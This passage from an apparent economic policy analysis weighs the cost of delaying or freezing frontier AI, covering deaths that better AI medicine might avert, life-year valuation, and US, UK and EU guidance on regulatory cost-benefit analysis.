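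### When delay costs lives

The strongest reason against delay is that better AI could prevent deaths. About 3 million Americans die each year. If the delayed systems would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 30,000 more deaths, a loss valued at $300 billion. That is about five to seven times the loss of consumer surplus, and it raises the break-even cut in risk to about 0.01 percentage points.

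The 1 percent is a large assumption, since 30,000 deaths is about three quarters of annual US road deaths. Some medical progress would also continue during a freeze. If half of the gain still arrived on time, the cost would be $150 billion.

Some people expect far more from AI. If it would halve the number of deaths, a year's delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths, a loss valued at $15 trillion, and a freeze would have to lower everyone's risk by 0.44 percentage points to be worthwhile. Jones's earlier growth model gives a similar threshold of about 0.6 points for the same fall in mortality. Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence early rests on still larger gains in life expectancy. The risk reduction needed to justify a freeze therefore depends more on guesses about AI's medical benefits than on anything the surveys measured.

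These figures give every death the same value, but most people who die in a given year are old. An alternative is to value each lost year of life at $250,000, as Jones did in the growth model. If people saved by better medicine live ten more years on average, each averted death is worth $2.5 million, and the cost of the delay falls from $300 billion to $75 billion.

The same change hardly affects the value of preventing a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would kill people of all ages, who have about 40 years left on average. Counting life-years therefore favors waiting. With consumer surplus included, the threshold falls from about 0.01 to 0.004 percentage points. If AI slowed aging and gave each person 40 extra years, the cost of the delay would return to $300 billion, and more years would raise it further.

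Valuing life-years is controversial because studies haven't found that people's willingness to pay for safety falls in proportion to the years they have left. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing the lives of people over 70 at 37 percent less in an analysis of air pollution, critics called it a "senior death discount," and the agency dropped the idea in 2003.

### What the totals leave out

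The dollar figures for the three restrictions cover American consumers aged 18 to 64. Other effects would raise or lower the cost.

| Left out | Effect on the cost of a restriction |
|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI, and their customers | Raises it |
| AI companies' profits | Raises it |
| Research spending that a freeze would save | Lowers it |
| Users over 64 | Raises it |
| Users in other countries | Raises it |
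| Benefits to non-users, such as safer software | Raises it |
| Harms to non-users, such as pressure to keep up with classmates who use AI | Lowers it |

Business use is probably the largest of these. The value of the working hours that AI saves rose by about $57 billion in a year, as much as consumers would lose from a freeze. However, some of that rise came from wider use of existing tools, and some of it overlaps with the consumer total.

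The net effect of a freeze on AI companies is unclear. They would lose the profits on better models, but they would stop paying to develop them, and their engineers and chips could do other work. A company whose finished model is withdrawn saves very little, because it has already paid to develop it.

A freeze would deny people in other countries the use of better models, but it would also make them safer if it lowered a worldwide risk. If only the United States stopped, foreign customers could buy from other suppliers, and the risk would probably fall by less.

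Most of the known effects raise the cost of the freeze. If everything left out made the freeze ten times as expensive, it would have to lower each person's risk by 0.013 to 0.019 percentage points, or at most about 1 in 5,000, to justify its cost.

### What official guidance asks for

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions for analyzing the costs and benefits of regulations. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to revoke the 2023 version and bring back the 2003 one. OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The order also required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for removal whenever they propose a new one.

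The 2003 circular treats forgone benefits as a real cost. Agencies following it should compare a rule with what would happen without the rule, and should include gains and losses in consumer and producer surplus as well as the cost of compliance. An agency that counted only what AI companies spend to follow a safety rule would leave out the changes in surplus that the circular includes.

It accepts surveys of what people say they would pay, but prefers evidence from real choices. Researchers should describe the good clearly, remind people of substitutes, and check that respondents place a higher value on a larger amount of the good. The AI surveys fall short on some of these points. The researchers didn't make clear whether people would lose one tool or all of them, and didn't ask a separate group about losing only the newest models.

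When an agency can't put a value on an important effect, the circular calls for a break-even analysis like the one above. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, which would include a freeze, it also calls for estimates of the probability of different outcomes. It suggests that agencies consider presenting results for deaths in both lives and life-years, with a higher value per life-year for older people. According to the circular, the VSL does not apply to very large changes in a person's risk.

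The 2003 circular uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version used 2 percent. Suppose a one-year freeze leaves users permanently $60 billion a year worse off. The total loss is about $3 trillion at 2 percent, $2 trillion at 3 percent and $830 billion at 7 percent. A high rate also reduces the weight given to distant dangers. At 7 percent, a death ten years from now counts half as much as one today, so a freeze has to lower the risk of a catastrophe that far away by twice as much to justify the same loss.

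In Britain, officials follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraising public policies and projects. Under its 2022 edition, they valued goods at market prices where possible, otherwise by inferring values from people's choices, and failing that by using surveys. They also calculated switching values, the points at which a change in one assumption would alter the recommendation. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026) replaced that edition. Under it, officials should match the amount of analysis to a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk, so a national freeze on frontier AI would need extensive analysis.

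HM Treasury has acknowledged that its guidance handles very large changes badly. Its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists the assessment of transformational change among the problems the Treasury is working on. This is a serious gap for AI because standard methods assume prices and incomes stay roughly the same with or without the policy.

None of this guidance would have required an analysis of the June order, because Circular A-4 covers rules that apply generally and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 through a letter to one company.

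The European Commission published a formal assessment of the European Union's AI Act with its proposal in 2021. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It described expected benefits, such as fewer injuries and less discrimination, but gave no total in euros. It also did not estimate what users would lose if a company released a product late in Europe or not at all. The 2021 estimates did not cover the duties that legislators later added for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.
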